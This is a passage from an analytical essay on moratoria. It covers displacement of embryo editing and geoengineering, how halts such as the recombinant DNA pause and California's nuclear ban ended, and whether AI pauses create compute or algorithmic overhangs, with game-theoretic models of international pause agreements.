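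Interest in going abroad has a clear legal cause that predates the 2025 call. Since December 2015, Congress has put a clause in the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and such a trial can't lawfully begin without the agency's permission. But a company can edit embryos in an American laboratory with private money, unless state law forbids it. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to move only the last step, starting the pregnancy, and they can do years of preparation at home first.

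Heritable embryo editing would have few places to go. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly permitted it. A "permissive" jurisdiction is usually one whose law is silent or ambiguous. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines, for example, included a section on heritable editing that some ethicists read as permission, though an older statute seems to forbid it. A country can also close such a gap quickly once someone draws attention to it, as China did after He Jiankui's experiment.

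So far this is evidence only of intended displacement. At the end of 2025, none of these companies had announced a pregnancy or a trial abroad. The call for a ten-year moratorium can't have driven them out, because they were already organizing when it appeared and did not depend on the societies for money or approval. It may have deterred others, such as university scientists who might have joined the companies, but nobody has counted them.

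Companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics also sell genetic screening of embryos, which lets parents choose among the embryos they have without editing any. The business is legal in the United States and growing. It would probably have grown even without limits on editing, since screening works with existing fertility treatment and editing is not ready for patients.

### A cancelled balloon flight and the firms that followed

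Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, usually with fine particles put in the stratosphere. Scientists have studied it mostly with computer models. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and colleagues at Harvard planned a small outdoor test, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would carry instruments to about 20 kilometers and release up to two kilograms of mineral dust. Propellers would then drive the instruments back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and affected the air.

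The team first wanted to test the equipment over northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. They said that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. On March 31 an advisory committee that Harvard had set up recommended suspending the flight until the team had engaged with the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

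SCoPEx stopped because a university accepted its own committee's advice. No law had forbidden the project. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed on a text, often called a moratorium, against geoengineering that might harm biodiversity. But the text is non-binding and exempts small scientific studies, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

Private firms did not have such committees. In April 2022 Luke Iseman launched two balloons from Baja California in Mexico, each containing a few grams of sulfur dioxide. He had not asked any government or scientific body for approval, and the balloons carried no instruments to measure the result. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. After *MIT Technology Review* reported the flights that December, Mexico said it would prohibit such experiments, and in February 2023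 the company launched from Nevada instead.

Stardust Solutions is a more serious enterprise, founded in 2023 by physicists who had worked in Israel's nuclear program. It is developing its own reflective particle and says it will deploy the particle only at the request of governments. In October 2025 it raised $60 million, far more than SCoPEx ever had. At that point it had not published what the particle was made of. *Politico* reported that the company planned to begin tests in April 2026 that would release particles inside a modified aircraft, not into the open air.

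Make Sunsets' move to Nevada is a clear case of displacement, since the same people were doing the same thing in another country weeks after a government objected. There is much less evidence linking Make Sunsets or Stardust to the end of SCoPEx, and both companies would probably exist even if the Swedish flight had gone ahead. Iseman has cited a science fiction novel as an inspiration. Stardust's founders came from another field, and their investors were betting that governments would one day pay for cooling. The Harvard scientists did not join either company. Keith moved to the University of Chicago in 2023 to lead a research program, and Keutsch's group turned to other stratospheric work.

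Even so, the halt changed who was left. Suppose that four university teams and one private firm each plan an outdoor test, and public objections stop all four universities. The firm's share of the activity rises from a fifth to the whole, even though no tests have moved to it and the total has fallen. The public then learns less from the testing that remains. Make Sunsets and Stardust both fall short of a university experiment. Make Sunsets publicizes its launches but learns almost nothing from them, while Stardust employs capable scientists but has patents and investors to protect.

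It is therefore reasonable to worry that a halt will leave the field to less open groups, but this doesn't always happen. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, with public consultation and publication of the results. Open research can continue where a public body is willing to defend it. A law can also cover private firms, as Tennessee's did in 2024 and Florida's in 2025 by banning anyone from making such releases. Those laws would have stopped the Harvard team too, but they don't give the balloon sellers an advantage over it.

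### What makes an activity easy to move

An infrastructure project can move only if another place has power to spare. Bitcoin miners moved quickly because many keep their machines in shipping containers and need little besides electricity and an internet connection. Kazakhstan took in a large number of them in 2021 and had repeated power failures that winter. It then raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered mines. By 2026 it was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. AI data centers need elaborate cooling and fast fiber connections, so George and colleagues expect them to relocate more slowly. But an operator can run its computing in an existing data center in another country instead of moving its machines.

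A site with a large power connection also keeps its value when one use ends. Philpot reports that publicly listed bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other intensive computing, much of it for sites where they used to mine. A halt to one kind of computing can therefore free power for another.

Governments can at least track and limit this movement. Customs officers record imported machines, and utilities record the electricity they use. A host country can refuse new projects, as Malaysia has begun to do, and a country that makes the chips can restrict their export.

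Researchers carry much of what they need in their heads, and they have usually published the rest. A team that edits embryos needs a laboratory and a fertility clinic but no new power line. People who have never worked under a halt can also start using a published method, which is roughly what Iseman did with a balloon and some sulfur dioxide. Displacement is therefore hard to establish in research, because the newcomer may have no link to the scientist who stopped.

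Most scientists depend on grants, journals, colleagues and a good reputation, and they can lose all of these if they move their work elsewhere to avoid a professional moratorium. Someone with private investors and no academic career to lose depends on them much less. A voluntary halt in research therefore holds best among people who were already inclined to be careful, unless a law or a funder's contract extends it to the rest.

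## What ends a moratorium, and what follows it?

The condition for lifting a moratorium determines who has to act to end it and what happens if nobody does. Drafters have used four main kinds: a date, a document the authority itself must produce, an external condition that must be met, and a new political decision.

A moratorium with an end date expires by default. The Maine bill that the governor vetoed would have barred permits for data centers until November 2027, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Developers can wait out such a halt. Supporters have to win an extension or permanent rules before it expires, which gives them and the officials drafting the rules a reason to work quickly. But an extension can be easier to agree on than a permanent rule. The nine-month halt to American nuclear tests that Congress imposed in 1992 has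 in practice lasted 34 years.

If a halt lasts until an agency finishes a study or writes a policy, the agency controls both the timing and the conclusions. People who want to resume have a reason to supply data and press for a deadline, while supporters of the halt can always propose another question to study. Agency staff also have a reason to be slow, because they know the public will blame them for approving a harmful project but probably not for a good one that nobody built. The federal pause on virus research was meant to last a year but lasted more than three because the replacement policy took that long. The end of New York's data center order is also tied to a study. But an authority in a hurry can declare its own work finished, as Governor Abbott did in Texas.

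An external fact looks like a more objective condition for ending a moratorium, because the people who imposed the halt can't just announce that it has come true. But the people who could make it true may not care about the halt, and the halt's supporters may even prefer that the problem stay unsolved. Opponents can try to solve the problem, but if they can't, they will attack the condition instead.

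The last kind of halt continues until a legislature or an official ends it. Supporters then only have to block a repeal, while opponents need a majority or a new officeholder. President Bush's limits on stem cell funding ended seven weeks after Barack Obama took office. The federal data center bill would create this kind of halt, lasting until Congress passed "comprehensive AI legislation".

### The recombinant DNA halt

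In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, developed a way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that spliced DNA carrying tumor virus genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut and in most biology laboratories. Berg postponed further experiments because he could not be sure his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and shown that the bacteria copied it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

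The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in April 1974 he gathered a small group that included James Watson and David Baltimore. In a letter published in *Science* that July, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. They urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask for a halt. Much of the field could therefore carry on, and Stanford filed a patent application on the basic technique that November.

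Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The claim is still believable, because few groups could do the experiments, the most respected people in the field had signed the letter, and everyone knew that an international meeting would take up the question within months.

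The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most participants agreed that the work should resume under strict precautions. An NIH committee set up the previous autumn met immediately afterwards and recommended using the Asilomar proposals as provisional rules. The halt had lasted seven months, though NIH did not publish its full guidelines until July 1976.

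Under the guidelines, researchers had to match each type of experiment to two kinds of protection. Physical containment ranged from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers on the way out. P3 laboratories were kept at negative air pressure. Biological containment used weakened bacteria. At the level called EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required confirming this by feeding the bacteria to animals. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained forbidden. NIH funded the vast majority of the work, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. It relaxed the rules over the next few years as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

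In July 1976, when Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 experiments for three months and later extended the halt. A panel of residents, most of them without scientific training, studied the question and recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. The council adopted these as an ordinance in February 1977. The library's history leaves out this ordinance when it says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

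The national halt ended quickly mainly because the people who called it wanted to do the experiments. They also organized the meeting that would decide when to resume. This was a conflict of interest, and they kept the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. But microbiologists already knew how to contain dangerous organisms, an advantage many later reviewers lacked, so the participants could agree on precautions without first settling how great the danger was.

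### California's nuclear moratorium

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear power plants until the country had a way to permanently dispose of high-level waste, which is mostly spent fuel and stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Legislators acted days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure.

Before the moratorium can end, California's energy commission must find that a demonstrated disposal technology exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission then reports this finding to the legislature and waits 100 legislative days, during which a majority in either house can reject it, according to the statute's wording in LegiScan's *CA AB65*. A companion section sets a similar condition for plants that reprocess spent fuel.

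The utility PG&E, which had hoped to build a string of plants along the coast, sued, arguing that federal law left nuclear safety to the federal government. It lost in the U.S. Supreme Court (*PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n*, 1983). The justices agreed that a state could not regulate nuclear safety, but held that it could decide whether it needed a plant and whether the plant made economic sense. California said its purpose was economic, because nobody could know a plant's full cost until the cost of disposing of its waste was known, and the justices accepted this. California would probably have lost if it had defended the moratorium as a safety measure.

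The federal government was supposed to begin taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the repository, but the Obama administration withdrew support, and federal law still requires Yucca Mountain to come first. *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, reports that neither the state commission nor the federal nuclear regulator has ever found that a disposal technology has been demonstrated. E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026) reports that in June Scott Peters, a California congressman whose district has a closed plant storing spent fuel, was still urging colleagues to face the "hard choices" they had avoided.

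A California utility can't open a repository in Nevada, and members of Congress have little reason to open one just to end California's moratorium. Opponents have therefore concentrated on changing the law. The environmental group Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) lists half a dozen attempts to get around the law in twenty years, all of which failed. The latest, AB 2647, would originally have exempted any reactor whose design the federal regulator had licensed. Lawmakers replaced the exemption with a study days before the bill's first committee hearing in April 2026, according to the Davis Vanguard (2026), a California news site.

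Governor Newsom signed the study bill on September 30. The moratorium remains in force, but according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), the energy commission must assess the case for new nuclear plants by January 1, 2028 and recommend changes to state law, including the two moratorium sections. The Assembly approved that text 71 to 1. A repeal would be unlikely to get as large a majority.

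The moratorium had discouraged some of the analysis that legislators would need to decide whether to end it, and the study may correct this. According to the bill's author, Lisa Calderon, when state agencies modeled ways of reaching zero-carbon electricity by 2045 in a 2021 exercise, they left out new nuclear plants because the moratorium forbade them. The new law expressly lets agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the moratorium.

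The law's defenders think the condition is working as intended. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a group that opposes new reactors, told the Davis Vanguard that the country was "hardly any closer" to disposing of its spent fuel than in 1976. But the law has also survived because few companies were pressing to build reactors. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close the state's last nuclear plant, says that no California utility has had "the slightest interest" in building more because the technology is so expensive (Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026)). If he is right, the moratorium has stopped few plants in recent decades. Utilities may be becoming more interested, since Southern California Edison supported the study.

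New Jersey had a similar waste condition for 49 years and repealed it in April 2026. Governor Mikie Sherrill said it required a disposal method that "quite literally, does not exist". The new law instead requires safe storage of the kind that existing plants already use. New Jersey was the sixth state in a decade to repeal a nuclear moratorium completely, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel, so none of the six repeals could have been a response to one opening.

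### The Dublin grid halt

Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. In November 2021 the country's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), decided against a moratorium but reserved the right to impose one, according to Data Centre Review's *CRU issues new criteria for data centre grid connection applications* (2021). The CRU told the grid operators to judge each application by stricter criteria, including whether the local network had room. Just before Christmas EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage grid, began telling companies that it would not connect any new data centers around Dublin until at least 2028 (RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*).

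The law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. Projects already in the pipeline could go ahead, so data centers' electricity use kept rising. But investment in new Irish sites had largely stopped by the end of 2025, according to Duggan's *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* (2025).

No one had formally declared a moratorium, so no one had set a condition for lifting it. Companies had to wait for the regulator to write a new policy. The CRU published a draft in February 2025 and the final version that December, four years after the halt began.

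The new policy requires data centers to bring much of their own power supply. A company that wants a 60-megawatt connection must provide new generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can reliably supply 60 megawatts and that sell their power on the wholesale market. It must also match at least 80 percent of its annual electricity use with new renewable projects in Ireland. A company using only wind power would need about 160 megawatts of turbines if the data center ran at full power all year and the turbines averaged 30 percent of their maximum output (0.8 × 60 ÷ 0.3). Companies have six years from start-up to reach the 80 percent. If they fall short, EirGrid may reduce or end the connection, according to *Storm in a DCCOPP* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

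These rules formally ended the halt, but they have not reopened Dublin to new data centers. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (May 2026) still called the area "fully constrained", partly because of the generators the rules require. When a power line fails, nearby generators send a surge of current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. More generators produce a larger surge, and around Dublin the surges can already exceed what the breakers can handle. EirGrid therefore can't accept new generators on most of the Dublin network until it has built more high-voltage lines, and a new data center doesn't qualify for a connection without a generator.

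EirGrid thinks it could connect 150 to 300 megawatts outside Dublin, near Galway, Limerick and Cork, but advises developers to expect many of those connections only from the mid-2030s. Developers have expressed interest in another 6,000 megawatts, so at most 5 percent of that would fit. Singapore also allowed only a small amount of new capacity when it reopened. In Ireland the limit comes from the network, so the regulator can't remove it by changing the policy.

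The policy may not last in its current form. On November 17, 2026, the High Court began hearing a challenge from three environmental groups, who object that the policy lets data centers rely on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). Lawyers for the regulator replied that the regulator's main role is to keep the electricity supply secure. Meanwhile, EirGrid warns companies that they apply at their own risk.

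### How New York's fracking pause became a ban

Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. By 2008 companies wanted to use it on a large scale in New York's part of the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation. The state's environmental department had last reviewed gas drilling in 1992, before fracking was in wide use. It began a new review in 2008 and issued no permits for high-volume fracking during the review.

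The department published drafts of its review in 2009 and 2011 and received more than 260,000 public comments, according to Babst Calland's *New York Issues Final Environmental Review on High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2015). In December 2014 the state health department recommended a ban. The environmental commissioner told Governor Andrew Cuomo's cabinet on December 17 that he would issue a binding statement to prohibit fracking, though the department did not finish its review until the following May. It formally prohibited fracking on June 29, 2015, nearly seven years after the review began, and the legislature wrote the ban into statute in 2020.

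Critics saw the order of events as evidence that politicians had made the decision first. The National Law Review, a legal news site, called the final statement a "fait accompli" that rested on "somewhat vague assertions" of health risk. Cuomo had also won reelection six weeks before the cabinet meeting. But the long wait had produced real information. The health department had studied research from states that had allowed fracking, including Pennsylvania, which had accepted the risks. Much of that research did not exist in 2008.

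The environmental department also gave uncertainty as a reason for the ban. *NY Finalizes Environmental Impact Statement Prohibiting HF* (Batikov, 2015) quotes its finding that no alternative would sufficiently reduce the environmental harm and "address the scientific uncertainties and risks to public health". To meet that standard, the industry would have had to show that the remaining risks were acceptable, which was difficult in a state where it could not drill.

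Making the pause permanent also caused little disruption, because there were no high-volume wells to close and no crews to lay off. The department formally chose the "No Action alternative", the option in an environmental review under which a proposed activity does not go ahead. Landowners lost the gas payments they had hoped for, but gas prices had fallen a long way since 2008 and many companies had lost interest. If the state had allowed drilling in 2009 and tried to stop it six years later, it would have faced much stronger resistance.

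### Does the trigger or the lifting condition better predict the length?

The table lists these cases with others from earlier sections. The genome editing entry is the 2015 summit's norm, which had conditions for lifting it but was not a formal moratorium.

| Halt | Trigger | Lifting condition | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Research | Document: a safety assessment | 7 months | NIH guidelines |
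| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | Research | Date, later extended | 7 months | City ordinance |
| US virus research, 2014 | Research | Document: a new policy | 38 months | Review of some proposals |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Research | External facts: safety and public agreement | 11 years so far | Still in place |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | Explosions | Date, later extended | 34 years so far | Still in place |
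| Texas environmental permits, 2026 | Infrastructure | Document: a completed review | 8 weeks | Approvals resumed |
| Singapore data centers, 2019 | Infrastructure | Document: a review | About 3 years | Rationed approvals |
| Dublin grid connections, 2021 | Infrastructure | None stated; a new policy in practice | 4 years | Power supply requirements |
| New York fracking, 2008 | Infrastructure | Document: an environmental review | Nearly 7 years | Permanent ban |
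| New Jersey nuclear plants, 1970s | Infrastructure | External fact: waste disposal | 49 years | Repeal |
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | Infrastructure | External fact: waste disposal | 50 years so far | Still in place |

A moratorium's trigger is a poor predictor of how long it lasts. Halts to research have lasted from seven months to eleven years, and halts to infrastructure from eight weeks to half a century. The condition for lifting a halt predicts its length somewhat better. Every halt that waited for a document or a new policy ended, at least formally, within seven years. The three that depended on external facts have each lasted more than a decade, and none has ended because its condition was met. End dates predict very little, since halts that had them lasted seven months in Cambridge and 34 years for nuclear tests.

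Eleven cases can't establish a rule, and these aren't fully independent. California and New Jersey were waiting for the same repository, so they count as little more than one observation. The eleven are also well-known cases, and people are less likely to remember a halt that expired quietly after six months. The drafters' intentions may also explain the pattern, since legislators who want a long halt can choose a condition they expect to remain unmet. In 1976, California's legislators knew that no repository existed.

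What the deciding body wants may matter more than either feature. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to go back to work, and Abbott had spoken of a pause and never of a ban. Cuomo had little to lose by prohibiting fracking. These differences could explain why halts with the same kind of condition lasted as little as eight weeks and as long as seven years. But it is easy to infer an official's wishes from the outcome, so a fair test would have to record them at the start of the halt.

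The local data center moratoria of 2025 and 2026 could provide better evidence of how moratoria end. There are hundreds of them, they cover similar facilities, and many have an expiry date, while others last until new zoning rules are adopted. By 2028 a researcher could count how many lapsed on time, how many were extended, and how many ended in a permanent ban.

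## What builds up while a moratorium is in force?

How a moratorium ends matters more if it leaves an overhang, the built-up capacity that makes a sudden jump possible. The type of overhang depends on what governments stop. If they stop the construction of new data centers, researchers can keep using the existing ones and finding ways to get more out of each chip, so developers have better methods when the moratorium ends. If governments instead stop AI research or large training runs, developers can end up with many more machines, because customers still want to use the existing models and factories can keep making chips for developers to install.

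After a moratorium ends, developers can exploit spare machines faster than better methods. A company could switch chips from serving customers to training and finish a large run within months. During a construction freeze, developers apply most better methods as they find them, so much of the progress comes before the freeze ends. The methods left over need larger machines, which somebody has to build first. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product.

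### What a two-year freeze lets through

Researchers combine machines and methods in a quantity they call effective compute:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a method halves the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* reports that published estimates of efficiency growth range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

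At the low end, compute grows 5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 15-fold. During a two-year freeze on compute alone, efficiency would still grow 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Growth multiplies, so the equivalent in years of normal progress is a ratio of logarithms, log 9 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.8. During a two-year freeze on algorithms alone, compute would grow 25-fold, equivalent to log 25 ÷ log 15 ≈ 1.2 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

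| Efficiency growth per year | Normal progress during a two-year compute freeze | Normal progress during a two-year algorithm freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 3-fold | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |

Neither freeze stops progress, and the better choice depends on whether efficiency grows faster than compute, with the switch somewhere between threefold and tenfold efficiency growth. The algorithm freeze in the table still lets developers train ever larger models with old methods. If a moratorium also stopped large training runs, progress during the two years would fall close to zero, but developers would have 25 times as many machines when it ended. A stricter moratorium therefore postpones more progress until after it ends.

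### How fast do the methods improve?

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Many of the estimates he reviews come from fitting a line to the models that reached some level of capability with the least compute, and often there are only a handful of these models.

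The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher. He fitted such a line at each of several capability levels and averaged the slopes, using weights he chose. His median slope gives 16-fold, and his overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The 60-fold row is therefore a high case even by his account.

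Lower estimates of algorithmic progress often leave something out. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay fixed, but Ho thinks better data may account for most of the gain attributed to algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this alongside two other estimates of three- to fourfold.

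The table treats compute and efficiency as independent, but efficiency depends partly on compute because some methods help more at larger scales. Ho describes an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the efficiency gains that seem to come from a steady flow of inventions may therefore come from using a few old ones in ever larger runs, which a compute freeze would stop. A team at the University of Chicago reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

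Both findings suggest that a compute freeze would allow less progress than the table implies, but how much less is uncertain. Gundlach's experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run, and Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks the likely explanation is better data, which a construction freeze would not restrict.

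A freeze on construction is also weaker than the freeze on compute in the table. Sites already under way would still open unless the rule covered them. Developers could also train for longer on the machines they had. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, though runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the leading companies don't use most of the world's chips, so they could rent or buy a larger share. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing for a year or two after the last building permit was issued.

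### A pause with a clock

Chips that pile up during a halt can undermine it long before it ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Both stop work on new capabilities and continue safety research, but either might secretly restart.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's. At the start, learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover a secret program and respond by restarting its own.

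This response window shrinks during the pause even though neither country has built a better model. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute. After a year, the follower's own research would run twice as fast as at the start. A secret program launched 12 months into the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, and one launched after 24 months would catch up in 5.74.

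Inspections can deter cheating if they are frequent enough. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances alone and the other never responds. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 3.2 + *p* × 1

which requires *p* to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. As the window shortens, inspectors have to look harder to reach that figure, and both governments pay for the extra effort. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's costs, they reach that limit when the window falls to 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause.

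| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

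Shared safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to fund more monitoring. The example stops at 31.8 months because, after that point, a cheater could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends.

The model's mechanism is more convincing than its dates. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. Gan also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself, although in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. Under the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader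 would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter anyone.

Gan's figure of fourfold annual growth in compute is also higher than the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Slower growth would give negotiators more time. Gan takes the growth as given, but an agreement that also stopped the supply of new chips would stop the window from shrinking.

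### The case that a pause backfires

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September, Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that such a halt would make AI more dangerous, because researchers learn to make AI safe by testing real models and correcting their faults before building the next ones. If capabilities jump after a halt, researchers lose the chance to study the levels in between.

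Belrose expected the jump to come from hardware. Most pause proposals did not restrict chips, because chips have many other uses, and the computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. That estimate now looks low. Epoch AI has measured an improvement of 49 percent a year since 2023, which would raise the figure to about 54 times, not counting any increase in the number of chips.

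Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) applies the argument to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China hold back AI software from about 2030 while their stock of compute keeps growing, to roughly 100 times its starting size by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. Forethought is concerned about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this loop run about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the loop would therefore run about 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the loop would run about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

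Under Plan A, unused algorithms would build up too. Companies could continue to study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could use all the forbidden algorithms at once.

These figures depend on a loop that nobody has observed at anything like that speed. Forethought accepts that compute shortages might prevent an explosion if there were no moratorium. It argues that, in that case, the chips accumulated during a moratorium could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

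### Staged lifting and limits on chips

An overhang matters only if developers can catch up with the old trend after the rule ends suddenly or someone evades it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) sets out these conditions and suggests a gradually rising ceiling on training compute.

Belrose objected that legal training runs would still grow faster than they would have without a pause. Whether they would depends on how quickly the authority raises the ceiling afterward. After a two-year halt, the largest permitted run would be 25 times smaller than the trend of fivefold annual growth implies. If the authority then let the ceiling rise fivefold a year, developers would stay two years behind the old trend, with no jump. If it allowed tenfold a year, Belrose's objection would hold for the roughly 4.6 years developers took to close the gap. Keeping to the slower schedule would be harder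 than setting it, because the hardware to exceed it would already exist, and companies and rival governments would press to end it early.

Governments could instead keep hardware from accumulating. Forethought leans toward this option, in which governments stop chip production and let software improve slowly. It argues that governments could easily bring more chips into use later, whereas people would fiercely resist destroying existing data centers.

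Supporters of letting compute grow answer that spare compute can make safer but less efficient designs practical. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) gives the example of models that reason in readable text, which helps people check what they are doing. Countries could ban more efficient designs that reason in a form nobody can read, and use extra chips to make up the lost performance. Forethought takes this point seriously and remains unsure which plan is safer.

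Part of the disagreement is about which overhang is harder to undo. *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as merely difficult. Chips are expensive to give up, but inspectors can find them and switch them off, whereas nobody can withdraw a published method. If algorithms kept getting more efficient for long enough, training a dangerous model might take only a single consumer graphics card. A long freeze on chips alone would therefore make later limits on training harder to enforce. This is one reason the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research as well as chips.

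A rapid catch-up is not necessarily worse than steady progress, either. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), separates the danger of each month spent with a powerful model from the danger of each step to a stronger one. If a developer has more compute after a pause, it passes through the later, riskier levels faster and so spends fewer months at each. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 of the 18-month development period raises the risk, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model. The result also assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubled that danger, fast catch-up could increase the total risk, as Belrose and Forethought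 fear.

### Do jumps follow halts?

The historical evidence for a jump after a pause is thin. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause imposed from outside, and then rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast gains followed, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend.

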